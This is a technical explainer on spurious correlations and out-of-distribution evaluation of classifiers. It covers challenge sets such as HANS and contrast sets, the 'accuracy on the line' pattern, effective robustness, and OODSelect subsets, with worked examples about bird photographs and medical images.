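Six networks from 2012 to 2018, all trained on ImageNet, scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet for the 113 classes the two share. It is unclear how much of this drop came from the random settings. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, drew a box around the labelled object in each of 18,574 photographs and ran networks on the contents of the box alone. The networks were 20 to 30 points more accurate than on the whole photographs. For bananas, accuracy rose from 27% to 70%.

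Borji concludes that part of the original drop came from scenes with several objects, where it is unclear which one the network should name. But cropping also removes most of the background, so some of the recovered accuracy may come from the effect that ObjectNet was built to measure. Even under his most generous assumption, a gap of at least 15 points remains.

Random settings also leave some correlations in place. Barbu and colleagues note that some objects are more likely to appear in somebody's hand, and that some classes tend to have particular colours. ObjectNet might therefore not reveal that a classifier relies on colour.

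Rendering gives tighter control than photography. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) describes about 27,540 images made by rotating 3D models and placing them in front of backgrounds. The images cover only 17 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes because each object needed a high-quality 3D model.

### Balanced groups and the number of rare examples

If the test examples are labeled for the spurious feature, researchers can report worst-group accuracy instead of creating new examples. On the CivilComments data in WILDS, worst-group accuracy was 56.0%, while average accuracy was 92.2%.

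The test can reveal a shortcut only if somebody has labelled the feature it relies on. If the images are grouped by background, a classifier that relies on a photographer's signature may do equally well in every group.

The rare groups also have to be large enough. If a classifier's true accuracy on a group is p and the test has n examples of that group, the standard error of the measured accuracy is:

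standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 50% accuracy, 25 examples give √(0.5 × 0.5 / 25) = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. The measured score could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Waterbirds on land make up 2.5% of the bird photographs, so collecting more of them at random quickly becomes expensive:

| Waterbirds on land | Standard error at 50% accuracy | Photographs to collect |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 points | 1,000 |
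| 100 | 5 points | 4,000 |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 16,000 |
| 2,500 | 1 point | 100,000 |

Halving the error takes four times as many examples. It usually takes much less work to search deliberately for ducks on lawns, or to put the birds on new backgrounds, as in the Waterbirds dataset.

Small groups also bias the worst-group score downwards, because the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be one that chance has lowered. The shape classifier is right 90% of the time in all four groups. With only 25 photographs in each rare group, its lowest group score would average about 86%.

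Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They recommend either random sampling or stratified sampling, which draws a planned number of examples from each group. They also argue that a small, well-designed test can be more valid than a large one.

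### A challenge set aimed at one rule

One shortcut in natural language inference is to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. In the MultiNLI training data, 2,158 pairs support this rule and only 261 contradict it. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a test called HANS to make this rule and two narrower versions of it fail.

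| Rule: answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| made only of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

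Each of the three rules has ten sentence templates, five where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. A program filled each template with nouns and verbs 1,000 times, producing 30,000 pairs. The test needs both kinds of template because a classifier that never answered "entailment" would score 100% if the test included only pairs that break the rule.

In 2019, McCoy and colleagues trained four networks on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS. All four were almost always right where the rules work, but most scores were below 10% where the rules fail. Guessing would have given 50%. BERT, the best of the four, had scored 84% on the ordinary MultiNLI test. Ravuru and Srivastava later used edits to show the same reliance on word overlap in BERT.

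HANS is harder than MultiNLI, and its sentences may confuse some readers. Online workers got 76% of a sample right, while three linguists got 97%. But the workers did about equally well on both halves, scoring 75% where the hypothesis followed and 77% where it didn't. If they had used the overlap rule, they would have done far worse on the second half.

Templates make it easy to produce many examples, but a thousand sentences from one template are close to being copies. On HANS, BERT was right 39% of the time on pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but 0% of the time when the hypothesis swapped the subject and the object. The score therefore depends heavily on which templates the researchers wrote, and the standard error for 1,000 examples does not reflect that dependence. HANS also can't detect unrelated shortcuts, such as answering "contradiction"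 because a sentence contains "nobody".

### Contrast sets

Experts can build a contrast set without first naming the shortcut. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), they start from an ordinary test example, called the pivot, and edit it slightly, usually so that its correct label changes. A classifier that relies on a cue the edit left in place will keep its old answer.

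The idea has a simple formal version. The local decision boundary around a pivot x is the set of all nearby inputs together with their correct labels:

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

Here x′ is a nearby input, y′ is its correct label, d measures the distance between two inputs, and ε is the largest distance that counts as near. A contrast set is any sample from this set. No good formula exists for the distance between two sentences, so in practice experts judge what counts as a small change.

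Gardner and colleagues recommend roughly the following procedure:

1. List the abilities that the dataset should test. For a task about the order of events, these might be verb tense, conjunctions and the order of mention.
2. Draw pivots from the existing test set.
3. Edit each pivot by hand to change the correct label, and leave the rest of the wording alone, including any giveaways. Changing "once she was picked" to "before she was picked", for example, reverses the order of two events.
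4. Stay within the task's original purpose. The edits should test the same abilities more thoroughly, not add new ones.
5. Do not look at a model's answers while editing.
6. Record which ability each edit targets, so that the errors can be counted by type.

They prefer the dataset's makers to crowd workers, because the makers know best what it should test. They also advise against automating the edits, since a program that could reliably edit an example so that its correct label changes would mostly need to be able to do the task already.

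A contrast set has two scores. One is ordinary accuracy on the edited examples. The other is consistency, the share of sets in which the classifier gets every item right, including the pivot. The two can differ greatly. Take the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", and a classifier that understands simple statements but answers "contradiction" whenever it sees "not":

| Hypothesis | Correct label | Classifier's answer | Right? |
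|---|---|---|---|
| The dogs are outdoors. | entailment | entailment | yes |
| The dogs are not outdoors. | contradiction | contradiction | yes |
| The dogs are indoors. | contradiction | contradiction | yes |
| The dogs are not indoors. | entailment | contradiction | no |

The classifier is right on three items out of four. If every set in the test followed this pattern, its accuracy would be 75% and its consistency 0%. If it instead made the same number of errors at random, it would get about 32% of the sets completely right (0.75⁴).

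Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a model that was strong at the time on each. The measures differ between datasets, so the rows are not comparable.

| Dataset and task | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb: sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM: for or against a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
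| DROP: questions that need arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| NLVR2: statements about two photographs | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| MATRES: order of events | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| Quoref: who or what a phrase refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| UD English: grammatical structure | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| ROPES: applying a passage to a new case | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| MC-TACO: common sense about time | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

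Consistency falls as sets get larger, whatever the classifier does, so it should be compared with the consistency that independent errors would produce. The film reviews come in pairs, so independent errors would give 0.938 × 0.842, or 79%, close to the measured 77.8%. The grammar sentences also come in pairs, but independent errors would give about 30% and the measured figure is 17.3%. The parser often gave both versions of a sentence the same structure, so it got exactly one of them right. In "They demanded talks with great urgency", the last three words describe the demanding, but in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last four describe the talks. The parser seems to have had a fixed preference for each combination of words, which an ordinary test might never have exposed.

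Most edits took one to three minutes, so 1,000 examples would take 17 to 50 hours. The grammar edits took 10 to 15 minutes each, because few sentences could be changed in the right way and each new version needed a new analysis. Three people spent about 70 hours writing and checking 588 film reviews, or roughly seven minutes per review.

A poor result on a contrast set shows that a classifier makes mistakes near the pivot, but a good result is weaker evidence that it doesn't, since the experts try only a few of the possible edits. "Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" states that contrast sets "only have negative predictive power".

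They would also miss a shortcut whose cue changes along with the label. In one film review, the editors changed "quite sick by the end" to "quite happy by the end". A program that only counts positive and negative words could get both versions right, which may be one reason consistency on IMDb is so high.

### Varying the strength of the shortcut

All these tests break a correlation that already exists. A team that makes its own examples can also choose how strong the correlation is. In *SpurAudio*, Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026) mixed target sounds, such as a cough or a chainsaw, with unrelated background sounds, such as rain or a siren. Each background was 8 decibels quieter than the target, a margin based on measurements of everyday noise. Annotators checked the 50,116 mixtures for problems such as an inaudible background or a stray extra sound, and the final set has 16,378.

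The classifiers work from very few examples. In the five-example version, a classifier hears five labelled clips for each of five new classes and must then sort ten more clips per class. The test has three levels of difficulty:

- In-distribution: each class has the same backgrounds in the labelled clips and in the clips to be sorted.
- OOD: the pairings change, and classes share some backgrounds, so the background is no longer a reliable guide.
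- Hard OOD: every background in one class's labelled clips also occurs in the clips to be sorted from all the other classes. Matching by background now leads to wrong answers.

These are some of the five-example results:

| Sound network | Method of sorting | In-distribution | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet12, a small network | Nearest class average | 79.3% | 68.9% |
| CLAP, trained on sounds with captions | Nearest class average | 95.3% | 87.0% |
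| Qwen2-Audio-7B, an audio-language model from 2024 | Nearest class average | 94.7% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | Label propagation | 98.2% | 96.7% |
| AudioMAE, trained to fill in missing sound | Hela-VFA | 93.6% | 75.0% |

Accuracy fell further on the hard OOD version for all the methods compared, whether they had one labelled example per class or five. Louder backgrounds also widened the gap between in-distribution and OOD accuracy.

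A larger network raised the scores but did not remove the gap. The classification method mattered more. Label propagation, which classifies all the new clips together by passing labels between similar ones, reduced the gap for Qwen2-Audio from 9.7 points to 1.5. But it needs a whole batch of clips at once, so it would not suit a device that has to classify each sound as it arrives.

A further control supports the shortcut explanation. When the researchers removed the background from the clips to be sorted, accuracy was higher than on the OOD test but lower than on the in-distribution test. If backgrounds were only noise, the clips without them should have been the easiest, so the matching backgrounds in the in-distribution test must have helped.

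Abu Ayoub and colleagues overstate one result when they say the gap appears for every method and every number of examples. With a single labelled example, three methods on their smallest network scored up to 1.6 points higher on the OOD test. The hard version also changes more than the overlap. For a crackling fire, it replaces wind, knocking and thunder with a crying baby, a car horn and a siren. These may be more distracting at the same loudness, so part of the extra loss could be unrelated to the shortcut.

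### How these tests go wrong

A classifier may fail an edited example because the edit made it strange. One edited passage in ROPES describes frogs that are "difficult to see when on stormy days in the plants". McCoy and colleagues guarded against this in HANS by combining only nouns and verbs that make sense together, so it has no sentences in which a book reads a student. They also used only verbs that appear in the relevant constructions at least 50 times in the MultiNLI training data.

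Labels can also become doubtful. McCoy and colleagues couldn't always tell whether a sentence like "The judge helped the actor" contradicts "The actor helped the judge" or leaves it open, so they merged those two labels into "not entailed". In ObjectNet, Borji found photographs with wrong labels and others that people could hardly recognise.

The best check for both problems is to have people who did not write the edits answer the original and edited examples. Gardner and colleagues did this for four of their datasets, with the researchers themselves answering. On the film reviews, human scores fell by 0.4 points and the model's by 9.6, so the edited reviews were not much harder in themselves. On Quoref, human scores fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, which suggests that harder or noisier questions explain a good part of the model's drop. But the human scores are based on about 100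 questions, and the standard error of the 6.8-point drop is roughly 4 points.

Another mistake is to choose examples because a particular model gets them wrong. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) used the image network EfficientNet to select its pictures, and half of them were ones that EfficientNet had misclassified. Other networks may share its weaknesses, so people have an unfair advantage on that half. The paper therefore also compares people and networks on the other half alone, but this may favour the networks, since EfficientNet had recognised every picture in it. Gardner and colleagues accept using a model on a few trial edits to see which abilities are worth testing, but not while writing the test itself.

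Finally, developers can fit their models to the OOD test itself by keeping whichever setting scores best on it, as with the luckiest of the 100 bird classifiers. WILDS provides a separate OOD validation set from sources used in neither training nor testing, such as a third set of cameras for the wildlife photographs. Koh and colleagues ask developers to make all their choices on this set and use the OOD test only for the final evaluation. ObjectNet's creators forbid training on its images.

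The most direct way to spoil a challenge set is to train on examples made from its own templates. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new HANS-style pairs to the MultiNLI training data, after which BERT did very well on HANS. To find out whether BERT had dropped the overlap rule or just learned the templates, they trained it again with some templates left out. It handled some of the missing patterns well, but it scored 0% on passive sentences where the hypothesis followed from the premise, probably because the hypothesis never followed in the passive examples left in its training data. BERT had apparently replaced one shortcut with another, and a test on familiar templates would not have revealed this.

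## Reading out-of-distribution scores

Suppose a bird classifier scores 90% on photographs like its training data and 78% on photographs from a new country. As with the drops in WILDS, this drop alone can't show whether a shortcut failed or the new photographs are just harder. Comparing the classifier with many others on the same two tests helps distinguish these explanations.

### Accuracy on the line

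In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted OOD accuracy against in-distribution accuracy for more than 3,000 models. For each pair of in-distribution and OOD tests, they trained models on the same data but varied the design, the settings, the number of training examples and the length of training. On most pairs, the points fell close to a single rising line, a pattern now known as accuracy on the line.

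The line is straight only on a stretched scale. Accuracy can't pass 100%, so going from 95% to 96% is a bigger step than going from 50% to 51%. Miller and colleagues therefore used the probit scale, which converts an accuracy into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The line then has a slope a and an intercept b:

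probit(OOD accuracy) = a × probit(in-distribution accuracy) + b

The third column below gives R², the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | OOD test | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes | A new test set made in nearly the same way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet | A new test set made in nearly the same way | 0.996 | 219 |
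| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Camera-trap photographs, networks pretrained on ImageNet | Other camera traps | 0.881 | 66 |
| Camera-trap photographs, models trained from scratch | Other camera traps | 0.536 | 63 |

Old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as neural networks. More data or longer training moved a model along the line but not off it. But on the wildlife photographs, pretrained networks followed a different line from models trained from scratch, so comparisons are fair only between models trained on the same data.

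Some pairs of test sets showed no clear linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. On Camelyon17, the tumour-slide dataset in WILDS, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% on slides from the new hospital. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the spread.

### Effective robustness

Once there is a line, a model's distance above it is more informative than its raw OOD score. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) introduced the name effective robustness for this distance:

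effective robustness = OOD accuracy − OOD accuracy that the line predicts from the in-distribution accuracy

In a hypothetical example, the line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy on the probit scale has slope a = 1 and intercept b = −0.5. A model with 90% in-distribution accuracy has a probit of 1.28. Subtracting 0.5 gives 0.78, which converts back to a predicted out-of-distribution accuracy of 78.3%.

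| Model | In-distribution | OOD | Predicted OOD | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: standard training | 90% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 0 |
| B: standard training, larger network | 95% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 0 |
| C: A retrained with a new method | 90% | 84.0% | 78.3% | +5.7 points |
| D: A retrained with another method | 80% | 70.0% | 63.4% | +6.6 points |

Model B has the best OOD score but no effective robustness, because any standard model with 95% accuracy would have done as well. Model D has the highest effective robustness but the worst OOD score of the four. For this reason, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* pairs effective robustness with relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that an intervention causes, which is +5.7 points for C and −8.3 for D. A useful method should raise both measures. In 2020, few image classifiers did so,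 and none had large values of both.

The bird classifier that scored 90% and 78% would fall on this line, next to model A. Its 12-point drop is typical of a standard model with its accuracy. It could still be using a shortcut, since all the models on a line may share one.

### The inference that shortcuts rarely matter

If models relied on a shortcut to different degrees, those that relied on it most would score highest in-distribution and lowest out-of-distribution, so a plot of the two scores would slope downward. Nearly all the published plots slope upward, and some researchers concluded from this that harmful shortcuts are uncommon in practice and that improving in-distribution accuracy is enough. Wenzel and colleagues reported that they "did not observe any trade-off between accuracy and robustness" in a large study of fine-tuned image networks.

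Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, likewise found that carefully implemented standard training matched the specialised methods they tested. Miller and colleagues qualified their own result, writing that improving in-distribution accuracy might be neither the only nor the best way to improve OOD accuracy.

Mania and Sra traced the line to two conditions, which also show when it should fail. The first is that examples are about as likely to occur in one test as in the other. The second is that a model seldom gets an example right that a more accurate model gets wrong. The bird classifiers break the second condition, since the less accurate shape classifier gets most ducks on lawns right and the background classifier gets none. A rising line is therefore evidence that such cases are too few to reverse the trend on that test and among those models, but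 they may be more common elsewhere.

### Datasets where the two accuracies move apart

Suppose a team builds classifiers that follow the background on a random share of photographs and the bird's shape on the rest. The original 95% match between background and label gives these scores:

| Share decided by background | In-distribution | Balanced backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| none | 90% | 90% |
| half | 92.5% | 70% |
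| all | 95% | 50% |

Every one-point gain on the ordinary test comes with an eight-point drop on the balanced one. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023), Teney, Lin and colleagues looked for the same pattern in datasets that researchers already used.

Their main case is the tumour slides. They took ten networks that the dataset's makers had trained from different random starting points and retrained only the last layer of each, for one to ten passes through the data. Using ten random seeds for each number of passes gave 1,000 models. Among models built on the same network, those with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to have lower accuracy at the new hospital, though their in-distribution accuracies varied little.

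To widen the range, they also trained 24 last layers at a time with a penalty on similarity, which pushed each layer to rely on different features. This made the pattern clearer. OOD accuracy rose with in-distribution accuracy up to a point and then fell.

Teney and colleagues say earlier researchers missed the falling pattern because of the models they chose. When Teney's team kept only the models trained for ten passes and put all ten networks into one plot, the pattern disappeared. The plot instead showed a vertical strip of models with similar in-distribution accuracy and very different OOD accuracy, much as Wenzel and colleagues had seen. Comparing many architectures doesn't necessarily help, because different architectures often learn similar things.

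They found inverse patterns on four of five further datasets, without using the similarity penalty. One task was sorting abstracts of scientific preprints into 172 subject categories, with test abstracts from a different period. Another was Waterbirds, where the result is less surprising because the photographs are composites, which are only loosely "real-world", and the test score covers only the worst-performing group.

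These results show that the trade-off exists, but not how common it is. Teams often train for many passes and keep the version with the best in-distribution accuracy, so they may discard the version that would have done best at a new hospital.

### Tests that never break the harmful correlation

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, give a different reason why OOD accuracy rises with in-distribution accuracy. They argue that many OOD tests change the data without changing the spurious correlations that a model could use as shortcuts. Such a test is misspecified for measuring reliance on shortcuts, even if its photographs are new.

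In words, a test is well specified if a classifier restricted to the core features beats one that uses every correlation in the training data. Write f_core for the first classifier, f_all for the second and acc for accuracy:

acc_OOD(f_core) > acc_OOD(f_all), although acc_ID(f_all) > acc_ID(f_core)

ID stands for the in-distribution test. On the balanced bird test, the left-hand condition holds by 90% to 50%. If the photographs instead came from a new country where 92% of backgrounds match, the three classifiers in the last table would score 90%, 91% and 92%. Their order would be the same as before and their points would form a neat rising line, so the background rule would look like an improvement.

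How far does the correlation have to shift? *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper, gives two possibilities: the correlation reverses, or its signal becomes sufficiently weak relative to the noise. A small calculation shows what "sufficiently" can mean. Let the label be +1 or −1, and let a core and a spurious feature each equal the label plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier on the training data adds the two features and takes the sign. In the OOD test, the spurious feature equals m times the label plus the same noise. The accuracies are then

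f_core: Φ(1), f_all: Φ((1 + m) / √2)

where Φ converts a probit back into an accuracy.

| Strength of the spurious feature (m) | Uses both features | Uses the core feature only |
|---|---|---|
| 1, as in training | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| 0.41 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0 | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| −1, reversed | 50.0% | 84.1% |

When a test halves the strength of the spurious feature, the classifier that uses the feature still ranks first. The order changes only when the strength falls below about 0.41. The ranking alone doesn't show that, in the row for 0.5, this classifier loses 6.5 points and the other loses none.

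Salaudeen and colleagues proved that accuracy on the line disappears when their conditions hold. They found that most of the leading OOD datasets still show the line and only a few are well specified. The tumour slides, the preprint abstracts and Waterbirds are candidates for being well specified, since Teney and colleagues found falling patterns on all of them. But a missing line doesn't prove that a dataset is well specified. If several rules fit the training data, models' accuracy can vary at the new hospital without the models that score better on familiar data doing systematically worse. The pattern also depends on which models are tested, as the tumour slides show.

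Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions when designing new tests. These are events, such as a pandemic, that change a correlation without anyone designing the change. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives a medical example of a fault such a test must catch. Many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A classifier that relies on the tube would miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. Testing it at a second hospital would not reveal the fault if patients there also already had tubes.

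Someone who follows the recommendation to prefer benchmarks without the line, and drops every benchmark on which ordinary accuracy carries over, will find that shortcuts matter on all the rest. They therefore can't use the remaining benchmarks to estimate how often shortcuts matter. The choice of benchmark also depends on what the classifier is for, as it did with the original bird photographs. If the classifier will be used only in the new country, the test there has ranked the classifiers correctly for average accuracy.

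### Subsets that an average hides

An OOD test can also mix examples on which a shortcut fails with many on which it still works. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, built a method called OODSelect to find the first kind, without any labels for the spurious feature:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same data and measure each one's in-distribution accuracy.
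2. Record which models get each OOD example right.
3. Choose a subset size S. Give every OOD example a weight between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights until in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the weighted examples are as negatively correlated as possible.
4. Measure the correlation on the selected examples again, with models that played no part in the selection.

The quantity to minimise in the third step is

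corr(acc_ID, acc_OOD(s)) + λ(S − |s|)²

Here s is the list of weights, |s| is their sum, and λ sets the penalty for missing the chosen size. Both accuracies are on the probit scale. The search may not find a negative subset, because there may not be one.

The chest X-ray task was to distinguish images with any abnormality from images with none. Across all 71,433 images from the OOD hospital, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86, but on a subset of 55,000 it was −0.60. The upward trend in the full set must therefore come mainly from the other 16,433 images. For wildlife photographs from a new camera location, the correlation fell from 0.89 on the full test set to −0.77 on a subset of up to 1,000 images.

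The table gives the largest subset in each test with a correlation of about −0.3 or below. Salaudeen and colleagues call a negative correlation weak if it is closer to zero than −0.3.

| OOD test | Examples | Largest negative subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments about other demographic groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
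| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects in another photo collection (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife at another camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches, after training on photographs, paintings and cartoons (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

Only the X-ray subset makes up more than half of its test set, and the sketch subset is too small to matter much. In the conference proceedings, Salaudeen and colleagues claim that averaging "can" produce the rising line, which seems better supported than the "often" in their preprint.

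A negative correlation gives the direction of the trend but not the size of the loss. MIT IMES's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, a news article about the study, reports that some of the best models at the first hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at the second. The 75% is a share of patients, not an error rate, so these models could be worst by a few points and still diagnose most of those patients correctly. In the wildlife subset, some models fell to chance or below, whereas on the tumour slides all of them stayed above chance.

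### Shortcut failures or hard examples

To test whether the selected examples were just difficult ones, such as blurred photographs, Salaudeen and colleagues also selected the examples that the most models got wrong. On those, the correlation was close to zero. This makes sense, because an example that every model gets wrong can't separate good models from bad ones. A negative correlation requires examples on which better models do worse than weaker ones. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation of the full test.

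They also tried choosing the images that looked least like the training data, measured by distance in the internal representation of CLIP, a network that matches images with text. These images mostly gave positive correlations too. An image can look unusual without breaking any correlation that the models use.

Wrong labels are harder to rule out. If somebody labels a duck as a landbird, a good classifier will predict "waterbird" and be marked wrong, while a poor one may predict "landbird" and be marked right. Mislabelled examples can therefore produce the falling pattern without any shortcut. They might account for part of a small subset like the 250 sketches, but it would be hard to explain 77% of a hospital's X-rays this way. A more plausible alternative there is that the hospital applies the label "no finding" by a different standard, since the models that had best learned the first hospitals'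 standard would then lose the most accuracy.

The X-ray records give some clues about what the selected patients have in common. The subset differs from the full set by statistically significant amounts in sex, race, support devices and a category of pleural conditions (those of the membrane around the lungs). But the pleural category rises only from 61% to 68%, which is too small a change to describe the subset. For the photographs, the researchers asked AI models what set the selected images apart. The models suggested features such as frost and motion blur for the wildlife images, but the researchers judged the results inconsistent.

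### Whether the search could create the pattern

If examples are chosen because accuracy on them correlates negatively with in-distribution accuracy, the chosen subset will show a negative correlation even in pure noise. Suppose 1,000 models answer 10,000 examples at random. On about half of the examples, the models with lower in-distribution accuracy will happen to do slightly better. Together, those 5,000 examples would show a correlation of roughly −0.87 among the 1,000 models, but about zero among 1,000 new models that also answer at random.

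The main safeguard is therefore the fourth step. Salaudeen and colleagues split their models into separate groups for choosing the examples, tuning the method and measuring the final correlation. The kind of noise just described would not carry over from one group to another.

Related models, such as ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, which are two sizes of one design, could still make the same chance errors. In a stricter check, the researchers kept whole families of models apart. For example, they might use ResNets to help choose the examples and vision transformers, which have a different design, to measure the result. The strength of the correlation changed, but their conclusions did not. Rank correlations, which a few extreme models can't dominate, gave similar results.

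Another of their checks for coherence is weaker. Subsets of different sizes overlapped far more than random ones would, but any stable search using the same answers would probably select the same examples.

None of these checks uses new examples. Results from the held-out models show that the pattern is real for those 55,000 X-rays, but without a rule for identifying such patients in advance, nobody can tell which future patients belong in the same group. The models are also older types, the most recent being vision transformers for images and GPT-2 for text, and all were trained on each benchmark's own training data.

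Vision-language models that had no training on these tasks instead showed positive correlations on the selected images, from 0.62 on the VLCS photographs to 1.00 on the tumour slides. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness. Both tests are out-of-distribution for these models, or both are in-distribution if the models' training data included the public datasets. Images that expose a shortcut learned from one training set may also not expose shortcuts learned from another.

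There is a more basic disagreement about what counts as spurious. One could argue that a correlation isn't spurious if it helps on the whole OOD test. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that some harmful correlations, such as those between gender and occupation, are present in nearly all real-world data. A model that exploits them can score well on average everywhere while doing badly for the people who don't fit them. Both sides may accept the same scores but disagree about whether the average is what matters. For a diagnostic tool, the average clearly isn't the only thing that matters.

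### Predicting OOD accuracy without labels

Labelling new data is expensive, so several methods try to estimate a model's OOD accuracy from unlabelled examples. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten of them on 29 datasets, using 1,444 models. Most methods worked on synthetic damage such as added blur or noise, but most failed on natural shifts.

These methods did particularly badly where spurious correlations are strong. Yu and colleagues tested them on three such datasets (Waterbirds, the celebrity photographs of CelebA and the chest X-rays of CheXpert), using the worst group in each as the OOD test. On each dataset, at most one method's ranking of the models had a correlation above 0.7 with their true accuracy. Many of the correlations with accuracy were negative, meaning that the models a method rated higher tended to be less accurate.

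Yu and colleagues suggest overconfidence as the cause. In CelebA's training data, most of the blond people are women and most of the black-haired people are men. A model that uses sex to predict hair colour will misclassify a blond man with high confidence.

This spoils the estimate from average thresholded confidence, one of the ten methods. The method sets a confidence threshold using labelled in-distribution examples, then predicts that accuracy on new examples will equal the share above the threshold. If the background classifier is as confident about ducks on lawns as about ducks on lakes, the method will predict about 95% accuracy on the lawn photographs, when the true accuracy is 0%. A classifier that relied less on the background would be less confident about those photographs but right more often, which could explain the negative correlations.

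Methods based on agreement between models have a similar weakness, because two models that use the same shortcut agree on wrong answers. For groups that break a suspected correlation, a few hundred labels are more useful than any of these estimates. CelebA's worst group has 180 test images, enough to measure an accuracy near 50% with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points.

### How to read a reported gain

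Suppose a paper reports that a new method raises OOD accuracy from 78.3% to 81.7%.

1. Look up the change in in-distribution accuracy. If it rose from 90% to 92%, the example line above predicts the whole gain, and the method has added no effective robustness. The line has to come from models with the same training data.
2. If the model lies above the line, check that its OOD accuracy also rose. Model D shows how a method can pass the first check by making the model worse.
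3. Ask which correlation the test breaks. A direct way to find out is to train a classifier on the suspected shortcut alone, such as the backgrounds with the birds cut out, and run it on the OOD test. If it does well, the test can't show whether the new method has removed that shortcut. Where a shortcut is already documented, measure reliance on it separately, in the spirit of Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?*, who compare OOD results with known failures of question-answering models.
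4. Look at the groups, or at a published OODSelect subset, as well as the average. A gain of 3.4 points can include a loss for the rare group.
5. Compare the gain with the variation between training runs. On the WILDS tumour slides, with their standard deviation of 6.4 points, one run with a gain of 3.4 would mean little.
6. Find out which data the developers used to choose their settings. If they used in-distribution accuracy, they may have thrown away better models, and the comparison may be unfair to either method. If they used the OOD test itself, the reported gain is probably too high.

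## Collecting more varied training data

The 95% match between bird and background is a property of the training photographs, so the most direct repair is to collect photographs in which the match is weaker. How much new data help depends on what they do to that match. Suppose the team adds to its thousand photographs and counts the mistakes that each rule makes on the enlarged training set:

| Photographs added | Backgrounds that match | Mistakes by the background rule | Mistakes by the shape rule |
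|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 50 | 100 |
| 1,000 from the same source | 95% | 100 | 200 |
| 1,000 from a country where 92% match | 93.5% | 130 | 200 |
| 1,000 with random backgrounds | 72.5% | 550 | 200 |
| 100 from the two rare groups | 86% | 150 | 110 |

Standard training favours the rule that makes fewer mistakes. Adding 56 photographs of ducks on lawns and landbirds on water would be enough to make that the shape rule, while adding a thousand more from the same source would not. In practice a team should collect many more than 56, because networks tend to learn the easier feature even when it predicts slightly less well. Removing the correlation entirely would take 900 such photographs.

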